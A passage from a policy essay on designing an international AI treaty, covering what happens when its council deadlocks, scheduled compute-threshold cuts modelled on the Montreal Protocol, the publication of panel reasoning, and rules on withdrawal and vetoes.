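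The arrangement still depends on the panel's willingness to deliver bad news. *What Plan A Cannot Verify*, an essay its author drafted with AI systems, points out that in Plan A's own appendix on possible failures, the monitoring works, but regulators defer to the companies they oversee and officials approve safety cases because they want the plan to succeed. Publishing the panel's reasoning and any dissenting opinions would make such failures harder to hide, though the parts that describe dangerous methods would have to stay secret.

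### What happens when members deadlock

Who benefits from delay depends on what happens to the line when the council deadlocks. If the line stays where it is, the project's owners can obstruct every meeting and keep their monopoly. If it rises by default, outside developers' governments can obstruct instead, and the line will rise without any evidence of safety. Keeping the line in place is safer, but it favours the party with the clearest commercial motive for delay.

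On a compute line, the scheduled yearly cuts would have to continue through a deadlock. Under the Montreal Protocol, the parties agreed on a series of cuts in advance, so the next cut still took effect when they failed to agree on anything new. If an AI treaty's schedule assumed threefold progress a year and the true rate were tenfold, outside developers' effective compute would still grow 11-fold during a two-year deadlock, compared with 100-fold without the schedule.

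A treaty could remove the owners' advantage by making deadlock hold back the project as well. If the panel reported that a level met the agreed conditions and the council failed to vote on it for a year, the project would have to stop training more capable models until the council reached a decision. A refusal with published reasons would count as a decision. The owners could still refuse an increase, but they would no longer gain by delaying the vote. The governments of outside developers might be tempted to cause a deadlock to halt the project, although their own companies would remain under the old line for as long as it lasted.

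No voting rule can stop a major power from leaving. Both the MIRI draft and its companion let a state withdraw on 12 months' notice, and require it to hand over or disable its large chip clusters in that time. A country that had just lost a vote on a matter it considered vital might refuse to do so, and the other members could then only let it go or threaten force. This is probably why Scher and colleagues give the United States and China a veto. But the veto also lets either country block a cut that the technical body considers urgent. A treaty could keep both vetoes over increases and exempt scheduled cuts and cuts that offset measured progress in algorithms.
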